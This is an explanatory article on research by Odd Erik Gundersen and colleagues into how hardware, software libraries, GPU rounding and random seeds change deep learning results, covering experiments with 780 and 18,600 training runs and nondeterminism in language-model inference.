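# Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues on how hardware, software and random seeds change deep learning results

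## Why the same training code can give different results

Odd Erik Gundersen is an associate professor of computer science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and, according to NTNU's profile *Odd Erik Gundersen*, co-editor in chief of *AI Magazine*. Much of Gundersen's research is about reproducibility, meaning whether other scientists who redo an experiment reach the same conclusion. Some of this work is on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Gundersen's collaborators on it include Kevin Coakley, of NTNU and the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and Christine Kirkpatrick, of the San Diego centre.

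Gundersen and his colleagues study how much a model's measured performance changes when only the hardware, the software libraries or the random seed changes. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2022) varied the hardware and software across 780 runs, each a complete training and evaluation of a model. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) varied the seed across 18,600 runs.

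### Training, test accuracy and the random seed

A neural network is a long series of additions and multiplications whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network, computes how wrong the answers are, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with the next batch and goes through the whole dataset many times. Researchers then test the model on examples that were not in the training data. Test accuracy is the percentage of these that the model labels correctly, so 9,900 right answers out of 10,000 is 99%.

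Some of the randomness in training is deliberate. Random starting weights keep similar units of the network from all learning the same thing. Shuffling the examples makes the network less likely to fit itself to their order. Dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero during training, helps keep it from memorising examples. The random numbers for all three come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one starting number, the random seed. The same seed therefore gives the same starting weights, shuffling and dropout.

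Even with the same code, data and seed, training often produces different models, in large part because of how computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Single precision, a common number format in deep learning, uses 32 bits per number, which is enough for about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers that the format can hold lie 8 apart. It has no way to store 100,000,001, and the computer rounds that sum back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers then give two answers, depending on which pair the computer combines first:

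(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

The example is extreme, because in training a change of order usually alters only the last digits of a sum. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that sums occur throughout a network, in every matrix multiplication, the normalisation steps, the error and the weight updates. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a discrepancy in one step carries into all later steps. Summers and Dinneen tested the effect of such discrepancies by changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent. According to Coakley and Gundersen's summary, even that change led to substantial differences in performance.

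Parallel execution can change the order of additions from one run to the next on the same machine. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits a long sum among many threads. When several threads add to the same memory address, the hardware performs the additions one at a time, in no guaranteed order. Parallel execution can also change the order of the training data. If several processes prepare examples at the same time, the batches may arrive in the order in which the processes finish, whatever the seed.

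The other is the automatic selection of GPU routines, which Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) describe in detail in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch leave basic operations to cuDNN, a library of routines for NVIDIA's GPUs that offers several methods for each operation. On the first call, an "autotune" feature times the methods and keeps the fastest. The fastest method can differ between runs, and a different method may round differently. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that the frameworks' own documentation lists autotuning, along with the one-at-a-time additions, as a source of nondeterminism, which means that a computation can give different results when repeated with the same inputs.

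Library versions, compilers and processors usually stay the same on one machine, so their effect appears when an experiment moves to another. A new library version may compute the same operation by a different method or introduce a bug. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can turn a × b + c into one fused instruction that rounds once or two instructions that each round once. NVIDIA's matrix library chooses its routine partly by the type of chip, and the chips' matrix units handle intermediate digits differently from one generation to the next, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). In the workshop slides *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Coakley (2024) adds that the same GPU chip can give different outcomes on hardware from different manufacturers. The same seed also produces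 three different random sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, as Donaghy and colleagues explain.

### The measurements of Pham and colleagues

Gundersen's group started from a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues that measured how much accuracy varies between training runs. Pham's team trained six image classification networks on three datasets with various versions of the software, repeating each combination 16 times on the same machine, for a total of 2,304 runs and 4,838 hours of GPU time. They left the seeds free in half of the settings and fixed every seed in the other half. Fixing the seeds removes the deliberate randomness and leaves only the variation that comes from the software and hardware.

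When random seeds were not fixed, the accuracy of LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% over 16 runs. Four of those runs had learned almost nothing. Once Pham and colleagues excluded such weak models, the largest gap between runs of the same network was 10.8 percentage points, for the even smaller LeNet1 (87.8% to 98.6%). With all seeds fixed, the largest gap was 2.9 points (77.3% to 80.2%), for WRN-28-10, a network with 36.5 million weights that sorts pictures into 100 classes. Those 16 fixed-seed runs used the same GPU model and library versions.

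| Network | Widest spread, seeds free (points) | Widest spread, all seeds fixed (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet1 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The two headline figures come from different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the seeds. Fixing the seeds removed nearly all of the spread for LeNet1 but none for WRN-28-10. A test for unequal variance confirmed a difference between the two settings only for LeNet5, and 16 runs are few for such a test. Still, these results show no sign that a fixed seed made the scores steadier for the three larger networks.

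Accuracy on individual classes varied much more than the overall score. Across the fixed-seed runs of WRN-28-10, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 21 camel pictures, so the gap is 11 pictures, but a user who cares about one class would notice it.

The spread was also wide enough that researchers who trained each network only once could have ranked them in the wrong order. With fixed seeds, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, but the worst ResNet56 run (90.4%) scored below the best ResNet38 run (91.4%).

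Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners and found that 63.4% were unaware that the implementation can cause results to vary, and another 20.4% were unsure. In a sample of recent conference papers, the team found 225 that trained and evaluated deep learning systems. Only about a fifth of these measured the variation by repeating identical runs.

### Forty-one design decisions in six categories

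Pham and colleagues had sorted the causes into algorithmic and implementation-level ones. In the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2023, first posted in 2022), Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, extended this to design decisions throughout a machine learning study that can lead to a false conclusion. They found 41 in the literature and put them into six categories.

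Algorithmic factors are the randomness built into the training method, and the review has six of them:

- random starting weights
- layers with random behaviour, such as dropout
- the shuffling of data
- the random order of batches
- the random selection of input features, which matters mostly for older methods such as random forests
- the search for good hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training

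The last of these depends on the search method as well as on chance, because different methods find different settings. The review cites Reimers and Gurevych, who compared three methods and found that the choice of method caused significant variation.

Implementation factors are features of the software or hardware running an experiment that can change its result. The review lists seven: the seed value, the software and its versions, parallel execution, compiler settings, the automatic selection of routines, the processing unit, and rounding errors. The evidence on compilers comes from outside machine learning. Hong and colleagues found that a weather simulation was severely sensitive to the optimisation level of Intel's compiler. Gundersen and colleagues reason that deep learning could have the same problem because it relies just as heavily on floating-point arithmetic. They compare implementation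 factors to the differences between laboratories in the physical sciences.

The four remaining categories are study design, observation (the data and how researchers prepare them), evaluation and documentation. They cover problems such as weak baselines, test data that leak into training, missing error estimates and unpublished code.

The review by Gundersen and colleagues classes the seed value as an implementation factor and random weight initialization as an algorithm factor, although the seed affects results by determining the starting weights and the other random choices. Pham and colleagues instead treat the variation removed by fixing the seeds as algorithmic and whatever remains as implementation-level. Their 2.9 points therefore include no effect of the seed, whereas an "implementation factor" as Gundersen and colleagues use the term may be only a change of seed.

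The inventory is a good list of possible causes, but it does not rank them or estimate how much each one matters. That would take experiments, and Gundersen and colleagues ran none for it. They also gave up on a structured literature search because the obvious search terms returned too many irrelevant articles, and they expect to have missed some decisions.

### What counts as the same result

Whether a changed score matters depends on what a second experiment has to match. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is the ability of the same investigators to get the same result when they repeat an experiment. Reproducibility is the ability of an independent team to reach the same conclusions when they redo the experiment using whatever documentation the original team shared. On this view, someone else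 who runs the same program on the same hardware with the same software has only repeated the experiment. Gundersen writes that this means "only that someone else pushes a button" and sees little if any value in it.

The review illustrates three degrees of reproducibility with a classic experiment. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported that a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image, classified the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset better than a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Suppose another team now repeats the comparison using the paper, the public dataset and its own code.

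- The experiment is outcome reproducible if the new models give every test image the same label as the original models did. LeCun and colleagues did not publish those labels, so nobody can check. This is the normal situation, since only 4% of AI studies share their outcomes.
- It is analysis reproducible if some labels differ but the same analysis, here the error rate with an estimate of its uncertainty, again shows the convolutional network to be significantly better.
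- It is interpretation reproducible if the team analyses the results in another way, for instance with the F1-score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and still reaches the original conclusion.

A result is not outcome reproducible if even one predicted label changes, and using a different GPU can easily change one. The conclusion that the convolutional network is better can still hold when many labels change, if the performance gap between the two networks is wide enough.

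Researchers can make training deterministic, so that the same seed in the same environment (the combination of hardware and software) gives the same result each time. Pham and colleagues list four steps: fixing every seed, avoiding parallel data loading that can change the order of examples, restricting autotune to deterministic routines, and running the remaining order-sensitive operations on a single processor thread. Running everything on one thread would be safest, but many models would then take months or years to train.

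All this makes results repeatable only within one environment. The review cites Nagarajan and colleagues, who ran a deterministic program on two different GPUs. Each GPU produced the same result every time, but the results differed between the GPUs.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further by writing their own library of operations, with some loss of speed. The library does additions in one fixed order on all hardware, and its random numbers depend only on the seed and a position in the sequence. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and anyone can recompute a single training step, bit for bit, on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips. The deterministic modes of the usual frameworks don't offer this. But repeating a run exactly, with the same seed, can't show whether its score was lucky. For that reason Gundersen and colleagues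 want researchers to report how much performance varies over several runs, whether or not they can repeat any one of them exactly.

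## The 2022 experiment on hardware and software

Pham and colleagues repeated their training runs on a single machine, so their figures don't include variation between machines. In 2022, Coakley and colleagues measured that variation by training three small models on 13 processors with four sets of software and comparing the accuracy.

### Three models in 52 environments

The models are example programs from the public code repository of Keras, a library for building neural networks with TensorFlow:

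- a convolutional network that labels the handwritten digits of MNIST
- a bidirectional LSTM that decides whether a film review is positive or negative (an LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words; a bidirectional one reads from both ends)
- a dense network that separates fraudulent credit card payments from legitimate ones

The team modified the programs to make training deterministic. They ran them on four Intel CPUs (ordinary processors), six AMD CPUs and three NVIDIA GPUs from the Open Science Grid, a shared pool of research computers with many kinds of processor.

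They used containers to keep the software the same on all these machines. A container is a package that holds a program together with its libraries and operating system files. Two of the four containers came from the TensorFlow team and two from NVIDIA.

| Container | TensorFlow | CUDA | cuDNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow team, 2.8.0 | 2.8.0 | 11.2 | 8.1.0 |
| TensorFlow team, 2.9.1 | 2.9.1 | 11.2 | 8.1.0 |
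| NVIDIA, 22:03 | 2.8.0 | 11.6.1 | 8.3.3 |
| NVIDIA, 22:06 | 2.9.1 | 11.7 | 8.4.1 |

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general programs on its GPUs, and cuDNN builds on it. Coakley and colleagues combined 13 processors with four containers to make 52 environments. They ran each of the three models five times in each environment, for a total of 780 runs, or 260 per model.

For the sentiment model and the fraud model, the best and worst runs were more than 6 percentage points apart. The widest range, more than 8 points, came from the sentiment model on GPUs with the TensorFlow team's containers. Convolutional networks make very few mistakes on MNIST, and the digit model scored above 99% in every run, so its range was less than 1 point.

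### The cuDNN bug

Coakley and colleagues did five runs in each environment. A deterministic program should give the same result each time, but by repeating the runs, they found that the sentiment model's results varied on the same GPU in the TensorFlow team's containers. With one run per environment, the researchers would probably have attributed the whole 8 points to differences between environments.

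Each TensorFlow version appears in two containers with different versions of CUDA and cuDNN, so a problem confined to the TensorFlow team's containers is unlikely to come from TensorFlow itself. A bug in cuDNN 8.1.0 caused the problem by making bidirectional recurrent networks, such as the sentiment model, return nondeterministic outputs. CPUs don't use cuDNN, so the bug could affect at most 30 of the 260 sentiment runs (three GPUs, two containers, five runs each).

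Coakley and colleagues then rebuilt the 2.9.1 container with CUDA 11.3 and cuDNN 8.2.1 and ran the sentiment model again, and this time the results were deterministic. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but the TensorFlow team released a container with the faulty version in July 2022. A researcher who downloaded it had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

The 8-point range therefore includes variation within single environments. Coakley and colleagues do not state whether the sentiment model's 6-point range excludes the runs with the bug. The fraud model has no recurrent layers, so its range is clearer evidence of variation between environments.

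However, results can vary within one environment even without a bug. In *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024) fixed the seeds, hardware and library versions but let the GPU use its normal, nondeterministic operations. They trained image classifiers in 480 runs, using five seeds and two training algorithms. The largest difference between runs with identical settings was 1.81% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1.19% on pictures of cracked concrete. On mammograms, it was 4.77%, measured by how well the model ranked malignant cases above benign ones. In the worst case, deterministic training on the mammograms took 364 minutes instead of 304.

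### How far the ranges can be trusted

In their two-page paper, Coakley and colleagues give the ranges but not the individual scores, so a reader can't tell whether accuracy was spread evenly over the 6 points or whether a single unusual environment produced most of the gap. They also don't separate the effect of the processor from that of the container. All three models are small teaching examples in one framework.

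The range also tends to grow with the number of environments, because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If scores in different environments followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 1.3 points, the expected range would be about 3 points for 5 environments, 4.3 for 13 and 5.9 for 52. A range above 6 points over 52 environments is therefore compatible with fairly modest differences between most pairs. Repeated runs in the same environment don't change this calculation, because they are deterministic and add no new scores.

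A deterministic experiment also yields only one score per environment. If a model scores badly on a certain GPU, the GPU may be worse for that model, or the run may have been unlucky. To tell these apart, one has to train several models with different seeds on each GPU and compare the averages. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* for three NVIDIA GPUs with the same software. With ten models per GPU, ResNet-18, a common image network, averaged 93.33% on CIFAR-10 on a P100, 93.34% on an RTX5000 and 93.32% on a V100. The choice of GPU had practically no effect on the network's average accuracy. Much of the variation Coakley and colleagues found probably arose because a new environment acts like a new random draw, but their design can't confirm this. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't compare CPUs with GPUs or one library version with another.

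Gundersen's group had already found differences between platforms, the systems on which researchers set up, run and record experiments. Isdahl and Gundersen's *Out-of-the-Box Reproducibility* (2019) proposed a way to score platforms on their support for reproducibility, and BEAT and Floydhub scored highest. In *Do machine learning platforms provide out-of-the-box reproducibility?*, Gundersen, Shamsaliei and Isdahl (2021) ran the same experiment on four platforms. According to the summary by Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2025) in *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning*, the results differed significantly, meaning by more than chance would easily explain. None of the platforms in the study had every feature on the group's list for reproducible experiments.

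The later review by Gundersen and colleagues cites the platform study as evidence that the same seed gives different results on different platforms, and that software versions and processors can change results. The platform study supports the 2022 experiment's basic finding that moving an experiment can change its outcome. It is weaker evidence of how large the change is, since a statistically significant difference can be small. Moving to another platform can also change the processor and the libraries at the same time, which makes it hard to trace a difference to one of them.

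### Whether the effects add up

A new GPU, library version or seed can each shift a result. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether deliberate randomness and randomness from hardware and software shift results much more together than either does alone. They trained image networks with only the deliberate randomness (starting weights, shuffling and random changes to the training images), with only the randomness from hardware and software, with both, and, as a control, with neither.

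Zhuang and colleagues' clearest result concerns churn, the share of test examples on which two trained models give different labels. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, churn was 14.89% with deliberate randomness alone and 14.68% with hardware and software randomness alone. With both sources present, churn was about the same as with one, or only slightly higher, and so far below the sum of almost 30%. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. They infer that the total noise has an upper limit.

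A plausible explanation is that training amplifies small differences until the two models are about as far apart as any two trained from different seeds. Another disturbance would then change the outcome without widening the gap. This would also explain why fixing the seeds did so little to reduce the variation among the larger networks of Pham and colleagues. The remaining source of randomness would have been enough to produce most of it.

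The evidence on accuracy is weaker. On a V100, the accuracy of a small three-layer network had a standard deviation of 0.61 points with deliberate randomness, 0.31 with hardware and software randomness, and 0.91 with both, which is almost exactly the sum. On an RTX5000, the same network varied less with both sources (0.64) than with deliberate randomness alone (0.85). Each standard deviation comes from only ten models, so these figures are too noisy to show whether the effects on accuracy add up. The larger networks' accuracy varied little in any condition (at most 0.28 points).

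Coakley's 2024 slides include an unpublished comparison that is more directly relevant to the 2022 experiment. Coakley changed one or two of three things: the GPU, the TensorFlow version, and the CUDA and cuDNN versions. According to the slides, the effect "doesn't appear to be cumulative". This agrees with Zhuang and colleagues' result, but it is weak evidence because the slides present a chart without describing the experiment.

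If the effects aren't additive, removing one source of variation may reduce the total variation only a little while the others remain. Removing all of them can slow training. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic training took 1.01 times the usual GPU time for MobileNet on a V100 and 1.85 times for VGG-19. For one test network with large filters, on the older P100, it took almost 7.5 times as long.

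### Language models with sampling turned off

The experiments described so far concern training, but hardware can also change the answers of a trained model. Since 2025, several groups have measured this for large language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text.

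Rounding can change which token is most probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two texts differ from that point on, and each later token depends on the text before it.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two types of GPU, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They repeated these 12 configurations in three number formats. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, holds fewer than three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit single precision (FP32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

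| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model varied by about 1 point. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so a small difference has more time to grow. Higher precision greatly reduced divergence. On MATH500, the texts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged for more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32. FP32 uses about twice the memory and running time.

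Averaging over many samples also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues turned sampling back on and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem in BF16, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

Batch size can change results even on the same hardware. A company that serves a language model groups requests from different users into batches, and the GPU routines may split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues show that repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives the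 same bits every time, so parallel execution, a common alternative explanation, does not by itself make that operation unpredictable. They name the changing load on the server, and with it the batch size, as the primary cause (quoted in Willison, 2025). Their solution uses routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size.

Cooper and colleagues at Georgia Tech and the University of California, Merced, compared three generations of NVIDIA GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. With greedy decoding in BF16, the models' text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of the problems in a benchmark. On a single GPU, changing which prompts shared a batch altered up to 25% of the texts. These percentages count any difference in wording, so they are much higher than the share of answers that changed from right to wrong.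 The models had at most 8 billion weights, as did those of Yuan and colleagues, and neither study shows the size of the effect in the largest current models.

Two machines can also reach similar accuracy while giving different answers. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), researchers ran the same model file on a Mac and on an RB3, a small computer board, to see whether it could make decisions for drones. For the model Qwen2.5 1.5B, the Mac was right and the board wrong on 13 questions, and the reverse was true on 12, so their total scores were nearly equal. Each machine gave consistent answers. The researchers did not trace the differences to a particular routine or rounding step.

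Cooper and colleagues also found a false hardware effect, much as Coakley's team had with cuDNN. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, the later runs received a slightly different prompt. That change alone made up to 37.6% of the problems appear to give different text on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues used a fixed date for all the results they report.

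## The 2026 experiment on random seeds

The 2022 experiment kept the seed fixed and varied the hardware and software. In their 2026 study, published in *Scientific Reports* in May, Coakley and Gundersen instead kept the environment fixed and trained each model on each dataset 100 times, with a different seed each time. They varied the seed because it is easy to control, and because earlier studies had found that the various sources of randomness have similar effects, which are not additive.

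Most studies of variation use three to ten runs per model, too few to show how often a model does unusually badly. Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. Most scores were close together, but seeds with much better or worse results were easy to find. The 2026 study uses fewer seeds per model but covers more models and adds a second task, time series forecasting (predicting the next values in a series of measurements).

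### Models and datasets

The image models are ResNets with 18 to 110 layers and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. ViT-B-16, for example, is the "base" size with patches 16 pixels wide. The smallest image model has 270,000 weights and the largest 86 million. Coakley and Gundersen trained them on four datasets:

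- CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100
- Oxford Flowers, 8,189 pictures of 102 kinds of flower
- UC Merced, 2,100 aerial pictures of land in 21 classes

The forecasting models are NLinear, a linear model with as few as 10,000 weights; TSMixer, which consists of dense layers; and two transformers, iTransformer and Autoformer. Autoformer is the largest, with 10 to 15 million weights. Four of the six forecasting datasets (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2) contain measurements from electrical transformers. The other two are Traffic, from 862 road sensors around San Francisco, and Weather, from Germany. Each model read 96 time steps and forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720, a number called the horizon.

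The study has 28 image experiments and 158 forecasting experiments, each with 100 runs. The main analysis uses 122 performance distributions, all 28 from images and 94 from forecasting. Four models, six datasets and four horizons give 96 forecasting combinations, but two are missing because iTransformer ran out of GPU memory on the Traffic dataset at the two longest horizons. Coakley and Gundersen don't explain what the other 64 forecasting experiments were.

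### Deterministic settings in PyTorch and TensorFlow

Coakley and Gundersen trained all models on NVIDIA A100 GPUs with fixed software versions and the same 100 randomly chosen seeds. At the start of each run, they used its seed to initialize the random number generators of Python, the numerical library NumPy and the framework. They also switched on each framework's deterministic mode so that only the seed changed.

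According to PyTorch's documentation, the setting *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* makes PyTorch use routines that always give the same output for the same input. If no such routine exists, the program stops with an error. Convolutions on a GPU have a deterministic routine, for example, but running totals of floating-point numbers do not. Coakley and Gundersen also fixed a setting of NVIDIA's matrix library and left autotuning off.

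TensorFlow's equivalent command, *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism*, selects routines in which the timing of GPU threads can't change the result. According to its documentation, bugs may still leave some operations nondeterministic without any error message. Some data preparation steps can also become several orders of magnitude slower.

Both settings work only within one environment, as PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) confirms. A researcher with different hardware should therefore expect to reproduce the general spread of the 100 scores, but not the individual scores.

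To check the setup, Coakley and Gundersen trained with the same seed on every computer in their cluster for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) and compared the accuracy. This check would miss differences that appear later in training or that leave the number of correct answers unchanged.

### Measures of spread

The score for image models is accuracy. For forecasts it is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the forecast values and the true ones:

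MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ|) / n

Here y is a true value and ŷ is its forecast. A lower MAE means the forecasts are more accurate. If three forecasts miss by 1, 2 and 3 units, the MAE is 2.

Coakley and Gundersen describe each set of 100 scores with four measures:

- The range is the best score minus the worst.
- The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It uses all the scores, so one unusual run affects it less than the range.
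- Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive if there is a long tail of high values and negative if there is a long tail of low ones. For errors, a positive value is therefore a bad sign.
- The outlier count is the number of runs more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. If the middle half lies between 90% and 91%, any run below 88.5% or above 92.5% is an outlier.

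Even if scores follow a perfect bell curve, about one run in 100 counts as an outlier under this rule.

### How much the image models varied

| Model and dataset | Mean accuracy (%) | Range (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.19 | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05 | 3.19 | 0.61 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 65.66 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
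| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94 | 6.58 | 1.41 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 70.77 | 2.83 | 0.49 |
| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 81.00 | 9.02 | 1.78 |
| ViT-B-16, Oxford Flowers, random weights | 63.74 | 6.18 | 1.16 |
| ViT-B-16, Oxford Flowers, pretrained weights | 99.56 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Results for ResNet56 varied much more than those for the shallower ResNet20 and the deeper ResNet110 on both CIFAR datasets. One possible reason is that only ResNet110 had a warm-up, a different learning rate for the first five epochs. Coakley and Gundersen added it because ResNet110 had trouble getting started. ResNet56 may have been deep enough to need one too, but they did not test this.

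They looked for the reason ViT-B-8's range on CIFAR-10 (2.04 points) was twice as wide as ResNet110's. They recorded the size of the gradients, which are used to adjust the weights during training, and measured how much the error rose when they changed the trained weights slightly at random. Neither measure explained the difference, which they suggest may arise from the starting weights or early training.

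Ranges from different datasets are hard to compare because the test sets differ in size. One picture counts for 0.01 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures, but 0.24 points on UC Merced, which has 420. ResNet18's range of 5.24 points on UC Merced therefore equals 22 pictures, while ResNet20's range of 1.18 points on CIFAR-10 equals 118. Chance errors average out less in a small test set, so test set size probably explains part of the wide spread on UC Merced and Oxford Flowers.

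The pretrained ViT-B-16 started from weights already trained on a larger collection of pictures. Its range on Oxford Flowers was a seventh of the range from random weights, but its accuracy averaged 99.56%, so no run could be more than 0.44 points better than average. On UC Merced, where the pretrained model averaged 98.27%, its range was 2.62 points, compared with 4.52 from random weights. The pretrained models also trained for 50 epochs instead of 200 and mostly used other settings, so the starting weights may not explain the whole difference.

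### Whether scores follow a bell curve

Many common statistical tests assume that scores follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Coakley and Gundersen checked this assumption with the Shapiro–Wilk test, and 71 of the 122 distributions failed (12 of the 28 for images and 59 of the 94 for forecasting). The departure from a bell curve was large in 37 of the forecasting distributions and two of the image ones.

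They then tested whether most of the distributions were non-Gaussian. Running many tests produces some positive results by luck, so they applied a correction that makes each test stricter. After the correction, only forecasting had a clear non-Gaussian majority (p = 0.027, a 2.7% chance of such a result if both kinds were equally common). For all 122 distributions together, the corrected p-value was 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05.

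A majority is a strange threshold, however, because if all 28 image distributions were Gaussian, the Shapiro–Wilk test would wrongly reject about 5% of them, or one or two. It rejected 12, so image scores also depart from a Gaussian distribution more often than chance would explain, although usually not by much.

### Model size

Coakley and Gundersen compared pairs of models on the same dataset to see whether the larger or the smaller one varied less. For image models, size made no clear difference to the range. Across all pairs with the same kind of starting weights, the larger model had the narrower range 28 times and the smaller one 27 times. Larger image models tended to have fewer outliers, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

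In forecasting, the smaller model had the narrower range in 111 of 138 pairs, but this count overstates the evidence that small models are steadier. Autoformer, the largest model, is in 69 of those 111 pairs and had the widest range in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and horizon. Among the other three models, the smaller one had the narrower range in 42 of 68 pairs. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but they reuse the same distributions. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that size has no systematic effect and that the particular model may matter more.

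### Training length and early stopping

ResNet20's range on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.04 points after 10 epochs to 2.18 after 50 and 1.54 after 100, then rose to 1.81 before falling to 1.18 after 200. In their text, Coakley and Gundersen report a correlation of −0.975 between mean accuracy and range (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The caption of their table wrongly describes this as the correlation between epochs and range. The ResNet20 figures give −0.975 for accuracy and range, but only about −0.63 for epochs and range. The caption for the forecasting models has the same mistake.

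Forecasting models often got worse with more training, so the main experiments used early stopping, which ends training when the error on separate data stops improving. Coakley and Gundersen turned it off to study training length. The table shows the results on ETTh1 at horizon 96. Full training means 100 epochs for TSMixer and 10 for the others.

| Model | Mean error, early stopping | Range, early stopping | Mean error, full training | Range, full training |
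| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoformer | 0.4576 | 0.0644 | 0.5109 | 0.2688 |
| iTransformer | 0.4049 | 0.0040 | 0.4050 | 0.0045 |
| TSMixer | 0.3921 | 0.0033 | 0.3941 | 0.0057 |
| NLinear | 0.3952 | 0.0269 | 0.3922 | 0.0008 |

Coakley and Gundersen conclude that early stopping gives both good and steady results. This is true of Autoformer, whose range was four times as wide without it. But NLinear's range was more than 30 times as wide with early stopping, and its average error was slightly higher. Early stopping probably ended some NLinear runs before they had settled. If so, it may have caused some of the NLinear outliers in the main experiments.

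### Whether better models are steadier

Among the image models, Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable link between average accuracy and range. On CIFAR-100, ResNet56 was more accurate than ResNet20 on average but had almost three times the range. Among the forecasting models, those with lower average error tended to have narrower ranges, with a correlation of 0.42.

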